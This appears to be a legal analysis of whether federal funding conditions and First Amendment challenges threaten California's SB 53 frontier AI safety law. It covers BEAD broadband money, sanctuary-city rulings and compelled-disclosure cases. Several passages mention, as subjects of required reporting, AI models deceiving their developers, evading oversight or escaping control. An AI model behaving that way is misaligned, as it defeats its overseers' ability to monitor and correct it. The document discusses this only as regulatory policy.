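Commerce missed the order's March 2026 deadline to issue a notice denying non-deployment funds to states with onerous AI laws. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that his department hoped to finish general guidance on the funds within two months. At the end of June, Roth promised that guidance for "this summer". Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that she told a House subcommittee NTIA had made "no final decision" on the AI notice.

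NTIA's 3 September notice covers more construction in places that its earlier lists had missed. It leaves other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) notes that the later guidance will still have to identify the states that lose out on funding because of their AI laws.

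That could take a long time. NTIA said it would wait until it had a better idea of the new round's cost. The timetable allows up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 days for bidding and 90 more for NTIA's approval. If everyone used all 277 days, the round would end in early June 2027, about fifteen months after the order's deadline. States were still waiting at the end of September, when senators pressed the agency again (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

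No AI condition on BEAD money appears to have followed. The sum at stake is also shrinking. Researchers at New York Law School estimated that the new round could use about $5.3 billion if it covered the same kinds of locations as the first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*.

The order's instruction on discretionary grants, which officials award by judgement rather than by formula, reaches further because it covers every agency. No agency appears to have asked a state to promise not to enforce its AI law in return for a grant. The instruction does not cover most of the federal money states depend on, since Medicaid and most highway and school funding follow formulas set by Congress.

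Even a willing state agency might struggle to sign such a promise. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Similarly, Doug Dawson, a broadband consultant quoted in Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states*, says broadband offices cannot overturn AI laws, so legislatures would have to act.

### Did Congress authorise an AI condition?

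Congress holds the spending power, so an agency needs statutory authority to attach a condition to a grant. For BEAD, that statute is 47 U.S.C. 1702, in the U.S. Code's *Broadband Access* chapter. It requires NTIA to make grants "in accordance with this section, to bridge the digital divide". The section sets many conditions, on subjects such as network speed, reliability and how states choose providers, but it does not mention artificial intelligence.

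The administration's best argument would rest on subsection (i), which lets NTIA issue guidance "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the programme, including to get projects finished in a timely and effective manner. The December order sets up this argument by requiring the notice to describe how fragmented state AI regulation threatens BEAD construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. A government lawyer could argue that state AI laws discourage the use of AI, which reduces demand for broadband and so makes rural networks harder to finance.

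Every link in that chain is speculative, and the first is especially weak for the frontier laws. SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers and puts no duty on a company for providing internet service, and its incident reporting does not slow broadband construction. The penalty is also poorly suited to its stated purpose. Most of the uses states had planned for the leftover money were not construction, so withholding it would not get networks built sooner, and it would cut programmes that help people use them.

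NTIA also has to judge whether a state's proposed use of the money is in the public interest, and the administration could try to consider AI policy in that review. But the review concerns how the state will spend the grant, not what other laws it has. Since Loper Bright, NTIA cannot rely on courts to defer to its reading of either provision. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a similar condition from a budget bill, which would have linked broadband money to a pause on state AI laws.

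### The sanctuary city rulings

The first Trump administration tried a similar tactic on immigration. In January 2017 Trump ordered officials to make "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration agents, ineligible for federal grants. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that the executive branch could not withhold grants on that ground unless Congress authorised it.

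The government pointed out that the 2017 order applied only to the extent the law allowed. The court said this wording could not save an order whose plain purpose was to withhold the money. The December order contains a similar phrase, which probably would not save an AI funding condition in the Ninth Circuit either.

The Justice Department also attached immigration conditions to Byrne JAG, a policing grant that Congress distributes by formula. Cities and states had to give immigration agents access to their jails and notice of when they would release certain prisoners. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Chicago in 2018, the Third Circuit for Philadelphia and the Ninth for Los Angeles in 2019, and the First for Providence and other New England cities in 2020. These courts found no power in the grant statute to impose the conditions.

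The Second Circuit, which covers New York, disagreed in 2020. It upheld the conditions because the statute required applicants to certify that they would comply with "all other applicable Federal laws" and let the attorney general decide the form of the application. The Supreme Court never settled the split, because the parties dropped the cases after Joe Biden became president.

The Second Circuit's ruling is less of a danger to the RAISE Act than it looks. The court also began with the grant statute, where it found language it read as giving the attorney general authority to impose the conditions, and it tied those conditions to existing federal immigration laws. New York has no federal frontier AI safety law to certify compliance with, and BEAD's general clause on guidance is a weak substitute.

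Another Ninth Circuit decision, from 2019, matters more for California. It allowed the Justice Department to give extra points to cities that cooperated on immigration enforcement when it scored applications for a competitive police-hiring grant. Congress had given the department broad discretion over the programme, and cities could still win money without the points. An agency that marked down applicants from states with AI safety laws would therefore have a better defence than one that excluded those states outright.

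The second Trump administration has again attached immigration conditions to federal grants, and has fared poorly so far in the trial courts. In September 2025, for example, a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down the conditions on Department of Homeland Security disaster and security grants to a group of states.

### If Congress had set the condition itself

Even if a court found that section 1702 authorised an AI condition, that condition would still face the limits that the Supreme Court places on Congress.

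In Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a "bill of rights" in a federal grant statute. The Court held that the provision did not bind the state, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of the money. Justice William Rehnquist compared federal grants to contracts, which a state must accept knowingly. A state cannot tell from a general power to issue guidance about broadband projects that its funding may depend on its AI laws.

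The timing is also a problem for the administration. NTIA told the states in December 2024 that it had obligated the money to them, about a year before the executive order tied that money to their AI laws. The government would answer that it rescinded the non-deployment plans in June 2025, so any new approval can carry new terms. That is a fair reply if NTIA still has the authority to approve the leftover money, which the members of Congress deny.

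South Dakota v. Dole (1987) sets most of the remaining tests. Congress had told the transport secretary to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2. Under Dole, a condition must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the federal interest in the programme, and not induce the state to do something unconstitutional. The financial pressure on the state must also not amount to compulsion.

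The drinking age condition passed the relatedness test because teenagers were driving across state lines to drink, which made the roads less safe. The link between incident reports and rural broadband is much weaker. Roth told the House subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", which is true in that AI services are delivered over the internet. But so are banking, shopping and television, and by that reasoning a broadband grant could carry conditions on almost any state law. Still, the Supreme Court has never struck down a spending condition for being unrelated, so a state would be unwise to rely on this test alone.

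A challenge under the compulsion test has succeeded once at the Supreme Court, in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which Chief Justice John Roberts put at more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. Seven justices found the threat unconstitutional, and Roberts called it "a gun to the head". He noted that South Dakota, by comparison, had stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget.

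### California's share of the money

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) puts the state's BEAD allocation at about $1.86 billion, of which NTIA awarded $1.42 billion for construction. California could lose at most the remaining $440 million or so under the order's BEAD instruction. Any actual loss would be lower, because some of that money will pay for the new construction round.

The $440 million is about 0.14 per cent of California's 2025–26 state budget, which was about $321 billion, not counting the federal money that passes through it.

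| Money at stake | Share of the state's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota's highway funds (Dole) | Less than 0.5% | Upheld |
| California's leftover BEAD money, at most $440 million | About 0.14% | No condition yet |
| California's BEAD construction award, $1.42 billion | About 0.44% | State accepted, disputing the terms |
| All of a state's Medicaid money (NFIB) | More than 10% | Struck down |

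California's loss would have to be about 73 times as large to reach the level in NFIB. Roberts did not say where the line falls between the two cases, but as a share of the state budget, $440 million is below even the figure in Dole. A claim that the BEAD instruction coerces California would almost certainly fail. It would be stronger if many agencies imposed the same AI condition at once and a court added up the grants.

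California could also refuse the money, since the sum is so small. The state would lose some useful programmes, but its budget would not be damaged and SB 53 would stay fully in force.

### Condition 50

NTIA has already used BEAD to limit state regulation, though not of AI. Roth announced that providers receiving BEAD money would be exempt from state price caps and net neutrality rules across their whole service area, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*. The rule appeared as number 50 in the programme's terms and conditions on 18 November 2025, about three weeks before the AI order (NTIA (2025)).

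Under Condition 50, a state promises not to enforce any rule on the rates, terms or conditions of broadband service, or any net neutrality rule, against a funded provider or its affiliates anywhere in the state. The promise covers future rules as well as existing ones. It lasts through construction and for about ten years afterwards, a total that Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick puts at fourteen years. The state must copy the promise into its contract with every provider, which gives the provider its own right to enforce it. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) warns that changing the wording puts the state's award at risk, and asks providers to report any state that tries.

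The legal basis for Condition 50 is open to doubt. NTIA relies on the same subsection about timely and effective projects, and argues that price and net neutrality rules discourage investment and raise costs. Because Congress barred NTIA from regulating broadband rates, NTIA also infers that Congress would not have wanted states to regulate them. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar inference in the net neutrality case against the FCC. But Condition 50 has two advantages that an AI condition would lack. NTIA can cite economic research on how such rules affect fibre investment, and the rules concern the companies that are building the networks.

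New York has defiantly kept its law requiring cheap broadband plans for poor households, which survived years of litigation. Its broadband office said this spring that every provider must still follow the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. The state had not signed its contracts with providers at that point.

California had more at stake because its net neutrality law, which the industry had failed to block in court, is widely regarded as the strongest in the country. On 31 August NTIA awarded the state $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) urged Governor Newsom to challenge the condition before accepting the money. She calculated that about 69 per cent of it would go to five large companies: Comcast, AT&T, Verizon (which now owns Frontier), Amazon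 and SpaceX. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040.

The CPUC nevertheless ratified the construction plan unanimously on 17 September (Neenan, 2026, *CPUC Finalizes California’s BEAD Plan*). Newsom had until 1 November to accept the grant (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). In a letter dated 2 November, the CPUC accepted the award without suing first, but reserved the right to challenge the terms. It said it could not waive its legal duties or bind other California enforcement authorities, and would sign contracts with providers only if and when it and the federal government resolved their disagreements (The Dispute Index, 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*).

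NTIA maintains that the award terms still control. The administration was not giving California's concerns much weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

*California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California was the last state to accept BEAD money. Every state has therefore at least formally accepted a condition with a doubtful legal basis, including California, which had the strongest law to defend. NTIA achieved this without a court ruling, by setting a deadline for a grant that rural residents had been waiting for since 2021. Suing before accepting the money might have delayed broadband construction for years, and the governor would have taken the blame.

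California has not repealed its net neutrality law or said that it will stop enforcing it, and its position on the provider contracts could hold up the money as much as the law could. But the law may still become less effective. Van Schewick argues that such rules work mainly because companies expect the state to enforce them, and a provider with a contractual defence has less reason to fear enforcement.

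An AI condition would probably put less pressure on California. The leftover money is less than a third of the construction award and would not connect many homes. Newsom also leaves office in January, so his successor would make the decision.

An AI condition copied from Condition 50 could threaten SB 53 out of proportion to the money at stake. SpaceX and Amazon, which both have AI businesses, are due to receive BEAD money in California. If NTIA wrote an AI clause in the same form, covering each provider "or its affiliates", those companies could gain a private contractual defence against SB 53. Condition 50 does not give them one because it covers only broadband rules.

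### Suing for the money

A state could not challenge an AI funding condition until one existed. The Ninth Circuit let San Francisco and Santa Clara County sue over the 2017 order before they had lost any money, because the threat to their budgets was real enough. A suit today would be weaker, because Commerce has apparently published neither the notice nor the list the notice depends on.

Congress also made BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge. Section 1702 requires all such cases to be filed in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and requires the judge to uphold NTIA's decision unless it involved corruption, bias or similar misconduct. It also exempts the decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states normally use to sue federal agencies. The judge would not have to follow the sanctuary city rulings because they came from appeals courts elsewhere.

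A state's best answer is that these limits cover ordinary decisions about broadband plans, but not a condition that NTIA had no power to impose. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so very clearly, which helps the state. Still, even with a strong argument about section 1702, California could spend a year or more establishing that a judge may hear it.

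Suits over other grants would avoid the BEAD rules but would face a dispute over which court can hear them. The government argues that a state demanding payment under a signed grant agreement is bringing a contract claim, and that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court. In April 2025 the Supreme Court accepted this argument, by five votes to four, at an early stage of a case that California and other states had brought over cancelled teacher-training grants.

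Four months later, in a dispute over medical research grants, Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote to split such cases. A trial court may review an agency's general guidance, but claims over the cancelled grants themselves probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. A state is therefore better off challenging an AI policy when an agency announces it than waiting until the agency cancels its grant.

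Challenging the terms is harder after a state has signed. The government will say that the state agreed to them, and BEAD's terms also let the agency end an award that no longer serves its "program goals or agency priorities", to the extent the law permits. That is much of the reason to sue before accepting the money, as van Schewick recommended.

Congress made the BEAD money available until spent, so it will not expire during litigation. The greater risk is that NTIA gives a state's share to other states before the case is decided, since courts usually cannot order an agency to pay out money it has already committed elsewhere. A state on the Commerce list would need an early injunction to keep its share.

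## Do compelled safety disclosures violate the First Amendment?

Some compelled safety disclosures may violate the First Amendment. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment probably bars California from making large companies publish assessments of the risks they face from climate change. SB 53 also makes companies publish assessments of future risk. The same ruling let California continue collecting figures for companies' own greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 53's incident reports look much more like those figures.

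California could avoid a funding condition by declining the money, but it would have no similar way to avoid a ruling that its disclosure law violates the First Amendment. An AI company could seek such a ruling without waiting for the Justice Department. The December order also directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws whose disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment.

### How courts sort compelled disclosures

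The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In Wooley v. Maynard (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. The protection also covers statements of fact. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised reached the charities.

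Governments routinely require businesses to state facts on food labels, cigarette packets and share prospectuses. To allow for this, courts test such laws at three levels of strictness, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes. Strict scrutiny is the starting point for a law that dictates what somebody must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and comes from Central Hudson (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities. The state then needs only a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

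The lenient test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for that omission because an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts that customers need. Under Zauderer, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial state interest and do not unduly burden the speaker. Lawyers often call this rational basis review, and most laws reviewed this way survive.

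A safety law's chances therefore depend heavily on whether a court classes the reports it requires as commercial speech, and the Supreme Court has no settled definition of that term. It has often said that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, which would exclude almost every safety report. Lower courts usually also ask whether the speech concerns a product and has an economic motive. Several courts have applied Zauderer to health warnings and meat labels, but a minority of judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements.

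NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) made it harder for disclosure laws to qualify for the lenient Zauderer test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled for the centres by five votes to four, holding that Zauderer did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. California would rely on that reservation in defending SB 53.

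Since NIFLA, companies have argued that scientific disagreement makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones close to the body. It later rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a compulsory warning that a model might cause one would probably violate the First Amendment, but SB 53 requires no such warning.

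### Two rulings from 2024

The Ninth Circuit went further in two cases about online services. X Corp. v. Bonta concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge had applied Zauderer and let the law stand, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the category reports. It reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is expressing an opinion on a contested subject.

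The companies had already written some of those opinions into their own policies, but that made no difference. The court worried that otherwise almost any compelled report by a business about its activities would count as commercial speech, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Even so, the court suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies, which helps SB 53.

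NetChoice v. Bonta concerned California's design code for online services that children are likely to use. The code required companies to assess in writing whether each service could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked this requirement because it made companies form and express opinions about harmful speech, even though the assessments were confidential. But the court also indicated that a duty to measure and report risks other than exposure to speech the state considers harmful might raise no constitutional problem.

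### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024 over two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

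In August 2025, a trial judge refused to block either SB 253 or SB 261. That November, the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold during the appeal, but not SB 253. A year later, a divided panel decided the appeal, with Judge Jacqueline Nguyen writing for the majority and Judge Mark Bennett dissenting in part.

SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers' factories and customers' use of the product.

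The court classed the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court as saying that emissions disclosures work "like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may mean lower returns. Companies do not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to the figures or endorse the state's climate policy.

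The panel then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer's easier test was available. It accepted California's interests in giving investors accurate data and cutting emissions, and credited studies that found reductions of roughly 7 to 8 per cent under similar reporting rules. The business groups argued that the state could have limited the law to public companies or estimated the emissions itself, but the court disagreed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

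The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed strict scrutiny. The court applied that standard because the reports concern what many other businesses and customers do, and it found their link to the reporting company's own operations too weak to call them commercial speech. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court found neither accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The court also thought investors had little use for the information, and noted that California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

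SB 261 failed for a different reason. It requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should shape their strategy. The court called these predictions and judgments "subjective ideological assessments" on a contested political subject, and again applied strict scrutiny. California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

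The distinction between the scopes is less clear than the court's reasoning suggests. Scope 2 emissions are also released by someone else, yet the requirement to disclose them survived. The difference seems to have been that a company chooses how much power to buy and can read the amount off a bill.

The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only which claims were likely to succeed. The trial court must still rule on the merits and decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If the law cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could be struck down too, even though companies' first reports were due on 10 November. The deadline to ask a larger Ninth Circuit panel to rehear the case was around 23 November, and the Supreme Court could also take it up. Until the larger panel or the Supreme Court changes the opinion, its legal conclusions bind other Ninth Circuit panels.

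### xAI v. Bonta

Nine days after that decision, a Ninth Circuit panel heard the first major First Amendment case about AI transparency. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI models available to Californians. The law lists twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It covers models released as far back as January 2022 and applies to companies of any size.

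xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and is too vague. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of the law as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". OpenAI and Anthropic had no such difficulty and posted their summaries, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out.

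Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He started from strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent required, but concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal answered that the bias language came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute did not require companies to report on bias.

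He declined to use the lenient Zauderer test because the case was so far from misleading advertising, though he seemed inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. Under intermediate scrutiny, he thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI therefore lost, but the judge saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case. He has since paused the trial proceedings until the appeal ends, and AB 2013 remains in force.

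On appeal, xAI again asks for strict scrutiny. The fullest public statement of its theory is *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed at the Supreme Court in another company's case. xAI argues there that the Court has relaxed its scrutiny only for restrictions on commercial speech and for required disclosures of facts that correct misleading advertisements. It contends that an order to speak regulates no commercial speech when the company is saying nothing. It also argues that if states could demand facts merely because customers would find them useful, they could make Hermès explain who gets to buy its handbags or make Goldman Sachs report its junior bankers' hours. xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may get more lenient review because of their long history.

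California replies that consumers need the information to choose between AI models, and its attorney general called it "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also says that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 other scholars and groups argue in their brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), that commercial speech extends well beyond sales offers. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project compares the summaries to ingredient labels in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports relaxed review for laws that spread accurate information about products in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

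At the argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Under Sanchez, which resolves most of that question, the information must consist of facts about the company's own operations and have some bearing on a purchase or investment. AB 2013 fits fairly comfortably within those limits because it covers data the company has already collected and used. Popular AI found that the court had published no decision by 28 November, and there is no sign of one since.

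California will probably win this appeal. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology expects the same, according to Transformer. But a win would settle little about SB 53's risk assessments, because AB 2013, the law at issue, doesn't require any. The panel could also rule for California on a narrow ground, such as xAI's failure to show irreparable harm, without deciding the First Amendment question.

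xAI's other claims threaten SB 53 less. AB 2013's summaries are public, with no general right to hold back trade secrets, and its reach back to 2022 strengthens the argument that xAI built its datasets expecting to keep them private. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### A drug price case at the Supreme Court

xAI filed its brief in a case about Oregon's drug prices. Oregon requires manufacturers to report to a state agency on how they set the prices of certain drugs, including a written justification. A trial judge ruled for PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, on its First Amendment claim. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the appeals court reversed that ruling. It classed the reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on sale, and held that the law satisfied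 intermediate scrutiny.

PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take the case. On 22 June 2026 the justices invited the solicitor general to give the federal government's view, which they do for about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The petition's first question, reproduced in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, is whether a government reporting requirement receives and survives intermediate scrutiny whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product.

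A ruling for the drug makers could remove the precedent that protects most state reporting duties in the West, including some in SB 53. If the justices take the case, they will probably decide it in 2027 or 2028.

### Applying these rulings to SB 53

No court has ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. A judge would have to examine each duty separately, and the duties' chances of surviving vary a good deal. The last column gives a rough estimate for each under current Ninth Circuit precedent.

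| Duty | Who reads it | Closest comparison | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | State only | A company's own emissions (allowed) | Good |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | State only | Assessments of risks to children (blocked) | About even |
| Transparency report: facts about the model | Public | A company's own emissions; training data summaries | Very good |
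| Transparency report: catastrophic risk assessments | Public | Climate risk reports (blocked) | Less than even |
| Frontier framework | Public | Climate risk reports (blocked); existing moderation policies (probably allowed) | About even |

### Incident reports

Incident reporting laws mostly require developers to disclose facts about past events in their own operations. Compelled disclosure of similar facts survived in Sanchez.

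A challenger could argue that strict scrutiny applies because the reports are secret. Emissions figures counted as commercial speech because investors can read them, but no investor or customer sees a report to Cal OES, so the report arguably has nothing to do with any transaction. The challenger could also argue that the report calls for some judgment, since the developer has to explain why the event qualifies. Under the deception clause, the developer has to admit that its own model deceived it in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a company's product look harmful.

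California can cite *Stolfi* as a partial reply, because the court treated reports to a state agency as commercial speech. The parallel is imperfect because, as PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) notes, Oregon publishes the reports.

California's best argument is that the duty to report serious incidents could pass even strict scrutiny. The state has a compelling interest in learning that a model has killed someone or escaped its developer's control. The duty applies only after a serious event, and officials have no less restrictive way to find out. Companies don't always volunteer such news quickly, as OpenAI's five-day delay after Hugging Face disclosed its breach shows.

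Federal law has long imposed similar duties. Employers must report a worker's death to the safety regulator within eight hours. Banks must file confidential reports on transactions they suspect are criminal, which also requires judgment, and no court has held that this violates a bank's freedom of speech.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

The requirement that large developers send summaries to Cal OES is harder to defend. The summaries concern predictions of catastrophe rather than past events, and they cover models that a company uses itself and may never sell, so they have almost no connection to a customer. The requirement resembles the one for confidential assessments that the court blocked in NetChoice.

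SB 53's disclosures differ in subject from the assessments in NetChoice. A developer has to report on the chance that its own model will evade control or help someone build a weapon, which has little to do with censoring speech. NetChoice left room for that kind of duty, and this is California's best argument. The state can also argue that SB 53 only requires a company to summarise an assessment it has already made, not to form an opinion. X Corp. weakens this second argument because the court there gave full protection to existing opinions too.

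A court might also look to Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), which concerned information meant only for the state. California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, partly because the office rarely used the lists to start investigations and had failed to keep some of them confidential. By that standard, California would need to show that Cal OES reads the summaries, acts on them, and can keep them secure.

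The Legislature could lower the First Amendment risk by requiring companies to hand over the underlying assessment instead of a summary. Regulators often demand existing business records, and courts mostly treat those demands as search and privacy questions, whereas an order to write something new looks more like compelled speech.

### Transparency reports

Much of a transparency report should survive a First Amendment challenge. A model's release date and intended uses are ordinary facts about a commercial product, so there is a strong argument that Zauderer's lenient test would apply to them. The extent of outside evaluators' involvement is also a fact about the developer's own work.

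The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The court blocked SB 261 because it required companies to predict uncertain events and judge a contested political subject, and an assessment of whether a model might help kill more than 50 people does both. Many catastrophic risks also depend on what a malicious user would do with the model. A challenger would compare this to Scope 3 emissions disclosures, where the court refused to treat other people's conduct as part of the company's own business.

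California would answer that SB 53 requires a developer to report what its tests found about a product it built and is about to sell, whereas SB 261 required a retailer or a bank to speculate about future climate policy. Customers and investors have an obvious interest in the test results. A hospital choosing a chatbot may care little about bioweapons risk, but an insurer or a shareholder would care very much.

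That answer works best for test results. A developer that reports the share of tasks its model completed on a hacking test is describing a past measurement, but if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it is giving an opinion. The attorney general could help by reading the act to require mainly measurements, although the statute would still contain the words "catastrophic risk". A court might also uphold the requirement to disclose results and block the requirement to disclose conclusions. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie them to a product where possible.

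### Frontier frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 261 similarly required companies to disclose their climate risks and the measures they had adopted in response, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes. Under SB 53, a developer that considers runaway AI fanciful must still explain, in the state's categories, how it guards against a model that evades oversight. The Ninth Circuit objected to SB 261 partly because companies had to express value judgments within a framework the state had prescribed.

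California's best defense is that a framework describes what a company does. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations and need not say how likely a catastrophe is. The framework is therefore similar to the existing moderation policies that the X Corp. panel said a state could probably require companies to publish. The Legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks.

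Since 1999, the federal government has required thousands of plants that hold dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans. Each plan must describe a worst-case accident, even if the plant's manager thinks that accident is absurd, and the steps the plant takes to prevent one. If the First Amendment permits this requirement, it is hard to see why an AI company should be exempt from a similar one. A challenger would reply that engineers can calculate how far a chlorine cloud would drift, but there is no agreed method for calculating the chance that a model will escape.

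The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech rather than compelling it, and states may punish false commercial claims. A company could object if the attorney general used the ban against an executive's speech or essay about the future of AI, which might not be commercial speech, but the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes such a case unlikely.

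### If strict scrutiny applies

California would have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would find it harder to show that the law is narrowly tailored. In Sanchez the court suggested voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative, and frontier developers already publish a great deal voluntarily. That helps California argue that the law's burden is light, but it also helps a challenger argue that the law is unnecessary. The state would need to show that voluntary publication is unreliable, and it could cite the index that found four leading developers had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

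The court's other suggested alternative was to regulate emissions directly. The AI equivalent, such as requiring safety tests or banning the release of certain models, would burden companies far more than SB 53 does, but it would raise less of a compelled-speech problem because it would mostly govern conduct. The stronger rules that Newsom's agencies have proposed could therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment, though they would be more exposed to a Commerce Clause challenge.

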